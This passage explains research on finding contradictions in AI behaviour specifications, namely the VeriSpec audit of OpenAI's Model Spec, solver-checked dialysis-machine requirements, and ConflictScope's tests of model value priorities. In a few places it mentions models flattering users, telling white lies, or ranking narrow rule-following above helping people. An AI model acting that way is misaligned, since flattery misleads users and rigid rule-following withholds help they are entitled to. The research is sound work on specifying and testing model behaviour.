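Comparing all 81,810 pairs would take a lot of computation, and most pairs have nothing to do with each other. VeriSpec therefore sorted the rules by topic, such as output format or when to refuse, and combined small groups at the same level, which produced 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. The language model Claude Opus 5 examined each group five times. For each conflict it reported, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied and why no reply could satisfy both, and show that the surrounding text did not resolve the problem.

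The runs produced 13 distinct reports, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods that used the same language model and the same number of attempts.

| Method | Reported | Confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with the whole document | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| One prompt with the whole document | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
| Original text, one section at a time | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
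| Extracted rules, grouped by section | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by topic, no proof of conflict required | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

Requiring a proof reduced the reviewers' workload the most. Without it, they had to read about 74 reports for each confirmed contradiction, compared with fewer than three for VeriSpec. Most of the false reports described an apparent tension that an exception, an example or the levels of authority resolved. Grouping by topic also mattered, because the methods that worked section by section found only the one contradiction whose two rules are in the same section. With so few confirmed cases, the difference between three and five is weak evidence about which method finds more.

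### Two contradictions in the Model Spec

The contradiction within one section is between two system-level rules on legal restrictions. The first requires the model to operate within applicable law, including local law where OpenAI offers a local version. The second requires the model to tell the user whenever it leaves something out for legal reasons.

Suppose a country bans chatbots from discussing a certain court case and also bans them from revealing that they have left anything out. When a user asks about the case, the model has three options:

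- It can discuss the case, which breaks the law and therefore the first rule.
- It can leave the case out and say so, which also breaks the law.
- It can leave the case out silently, which breaks the second rule.

The minimal core consists of the two rules and the country's two bans. In a country that only restricts the content, the model can follow both rules by saying that it has left the content out.

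OpenAI could add an exception to the duty to disclose, but users in that country could not then tell that an answer was incomplete. This would be hard to reconcile with a commitment in the 2025 Model Spec to be more open about significant changes in behaviour, including those due to local laws. The company could also choose not to offer a local version there. Like the aircraft that takes the farmland route, the model would then never reach a situation where the rules conflict.

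The second contradiction involves user-level rules from different sections. One says that when a user asks the model to transform a text, the model should change only what the user asked it to change. The other says that code produced for practical use should typically run without syntax errors. Suppose a user pastes in a program with a missing bracket and asks the model to add explanatory comments and return only the code. Inserting the bracket would break the first rule, but leaving it out would produce a program that does not run.

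The model could mention the missing bracket in one of the comments. That might be the most helpful reply, but the program still wouldn't run. But this contradiction is weaker than the legal one, because a rule about how code should "typically" be allows occasional exceptions. A strict reader could therefore say that leaving the error in place breaks neither rule.

The other three confirmed cases concern fiction, translation and reassurance. In the translation case, a developer wants only a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which another program will process automatically. One rule requires the model to transform the text without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. According to its release notes, OpenAI had clarified its guidance on false premises in the August 2026 version that Xie and colleagues audited, but the two rules still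 conflict.

Xie and colleagues reported all five cases to the developers of the Model Spec, who responded positively and began internal discussions.

### Conflicts the audit may have missed

Xie and colleagues measured what share of VeriSpec's reports were correct, but they could not measure how many contradictions it missed because they had no complete list of those in the Model Spec. They note that the number of distinct reports levelled off at the fifth attempt, but that was the last attempt, so a sixth might have found more.

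The method defines conflicts only between pairs of rules, so it would not count a conflict like the one at the full shelter, where any two of the three rules are compatible but all three together are not. It also compares rules only within a group, so it may never compare two rules on different topics.

Leaving out pairs of rules at different levels is reasonable, since the higher rule wins. But an author might still want to know if a higher rule overrides a lower one in every situation where the lower one applies. The lower rule would then have no effect, and the mistake would go unnoticed because the levels of authority already resolve the conflict.

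Researchers can estimate how many contradictions an audit misses by planting some in a copy of the document and counting how many the audit finds. The estimate would depend on how closely the planted contradictions resembled real ones. Writers tend to notice and fix obvious contradictions, so those that remain are probably harder to find than the ones a researcher would invent.

### Translating principles into logic

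Xie and colleagues chose a language model as the checker because they think translating a specification into logic would lose too much of its meaning. The Model Spec contains permissions, defaults and soft obligations as well as strict requirements, and a formal translation can easily lose the distinctions between "may", "should" and "must". Rule languages like the one for care robots avoid some of this problem by limiting what authors can write, but the Model Spec already exists as ordinary prose. Translating it by hand would require experts and be expensive, and an automatic translation is likely to get these distinctions wrong.

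The case about reassurance illustrates the problem. One user-level rule says that a model may follow norms of politeness to avoid worsening a user's concerns about self-image. Another says that it should not flatter users. A parent describes putting a child at risk and then asks the model to say that she is not a bad mother. Let *r* mean that the reply reassures her. Assuming that reassurance here would be flattery, the second rule becomes "not *r*". The solver's result then depends on how the translator treats "may":

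- If "may" imposes no requirement, the solver makes *r* false and reports that the rules are consistent.
- If the translator mistakes "may" for "must", the first rule becomes *r*, and the solver reports a conflict.

Xie and colleagues count this case as a contradiction because one rule permits what the other forbids. A permission and a prohibition of the same act do contradict each other in standard deontic logic. But Xie and colleagues define two rules as inconsistent only if no reply can satisfy both, and a tactful reply without the reassurance would satisfy both. The Model Spec's guidance here is still mixed and worth fixing, but the model can respond without breaking either rule. Preserving the original wording and using human reviewers therefore did not prevent a mistake about what "may" requires.

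A language model's verdict also lacks the guarantee that a solver provides. When the model concludes that no reply can satisfy two rules, it may have overlooked a reply that does. The reviewers rejected eight of VeriSpec's 13 reports. Human review can catch false reports, but not contradictions that the model never reports.

### Comparing several translations

A solver's guarantee covers only the formulas it receives, which may not express what the writers meant. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, partly test for this mismatch with VERIMED. A language model independently translates each requirement into logic five times, and an SMT solver checks whether the translations are equivalent. If they are not, the requirement probably has more than one reasonable reading.

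Suppose a dialysis machine must keep its fluid between 33°C and 40°C. One translation might include both limits, another might exclude both, and a third might exclude only 33°C. To compare two of them, the solver makes two searches:

1. It looks for a state that the first translation allows and the second forbids.
2. It looks for a state that the second allows and the first forbids.

If both searches fail, the translations are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns a concrete state, such as a temperature of exactly 33°C, on which they differ.

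Hall and Eiers applied this method to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine and found that the translations of 12 differed. In one case, the requirements set one threshold for detecting air at flow rates of 0 to 200 mL per minute and another for 200 to 400, so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. The language model used the solver's examples to rewrite the 12 requirements until all five translations of each one agreed.

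Agreement among the five translations does not show that the new wording is right. Somebody has to decide which threshold applies at 200 mL per minute, and the system leaves the final review to a person. The translations also all come from the same language model, which could misread a requirement the same way every time. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they don't directly measure whether a translation matches the author's intention.

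The check of the whole set found no inconsistency but classified two requirements as redundant. One of these requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the venous line falls below a lower limit. Another requirement is that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so the alarm can never be triggered as long as this requirement holds.

Feng and colleagues' test for care robots would classify this as an inevitable conflict, because the alarm rule can apply only if the other requirement has already been broken. Neither label describes the situation well. The alarm exists for when the pressure is wrong, so deleting the rule as redundant could be dangerous. The solver treats "the pressure is always above the limit" as a fact, while an engineer might read it as a target that the machine could miss. Hall and Eiers recommend that an engineer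 examine such cases.

They also introduced a deliberate error into each of the 64 requirements, one at a time. One altered version required the opposite of the correct response to cold fluid. Every altered set was still consistent, so a search for contradictions would have found none of the errors. Comparing each altered requirement with the original revealed 63 of the 64 errors, but this comparison requires a correct original.

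This method suits machines with measurable states. Hall and Eiers described the dialysis machine with 85 variables, such as flow rates and whether an alarm is on, but flattery by a language model has no obvious variable. Some parts of a model specification are closer to the dialysis rules. OpenAI suggests that models acting on a user's behalf should record the agreed limits of a task in fields for permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost. A solver could check whether a trip that must include a flight and three hotel nights fits within a $4,000 limit.

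The two approaches can also work together. In another of Hall and Eiers's experiments, a language model answered 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do, and a solver checked the answers. The model's accuracy was 55.4% with no feedback on rejected answers, 80.0% with feedback identifying the violated requirements, and 98.5% when that feedback also included a counterexample.

### What developers leave to judgment

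OpenAI tries to address conflicts explicitly. For example, a model that must be both warm and honest should be polite but not tell white lies that amount to flattery. However, OpenAI does not expect explicit rules to cover everything that matters about a model's behaviour. For some difficult cases, the Model Spec lists considerations to balance, such as finishing a task quickly and avoiding actions that cannot be undone.

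Anthropic relies more heavily on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly favors cultivating good judgment over clear rules and decision procedures, but keeps a few hard constraints on things Claude should never do. It compares this approach to trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgment instead of following a rigid checklist. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles to handle new situations well.

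Anthropic also worries that training a model on a narrow rule could teach it to put following rules ahead of helping people. Its example, according to The Decoder, is a rule to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics.

OpenAI argues for detailed rules on the grounds that intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe," people outside the company would have no text to debate when they disagreed about what a model should refuse. OpenAI also thinks ambiguity becomes a bigger problem as models become more capable.

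The choice affects what an audit can find, because only strict requirements can be impossible to satisfy together. When a model has to weigh two considerations, it can always give one more weight. A search for contradictions would probably find fewer in a document like Anthropic's, though that would not make the model's decisions easier to predict. More specific instructions could still strictly conflict with the general document. Anthropic states that its supplementary guidelines should never conflict with the constitution as a whole, and a method like VeriSpec could help check this.

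When a specification doesn't settle a conflict between principles, the outcome depends on the model's own priorities. Liu, Ghate and colleagues measure these priorities in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* with a system called ConflictScope. It takes a list of values, generates realistic scenarios for each pair and filters out those without a genuine conflict. It then ranks the values based on the models' choices.

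In one scenario, a nursing-home resident has advanced pancreatic cancer but believes her condition is treatable. Her daughter asks a chatbot whether to tell her the truth. The chatbot can suggest ways to keep her comfortable without discussing the prognosis, which favours avoiding harm, or advise full disclosure, which favours honesty.

Liu and colleagues also had models rate each action on a scale from forbidden through permissible to required. These ratings help distinguish a conflict between strict rules from an ordinary choice. If disclosure and silence are both required, the model cannot respond to the daughter's question without breaking a rule. If both are permissible, it can, though the question may be painful.

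The rankings depended on the question format, with models giving more weight to helpfulness in simulated conversations than in multiple-choice questions about the same kind of conflict. Instructions placed before the conversation could partly shift their priorities. A developer who leaves such conflicts to a model's judgment should therefore test it in conversations, because its multiple-choice answers may not predict what it would tell the daughter.
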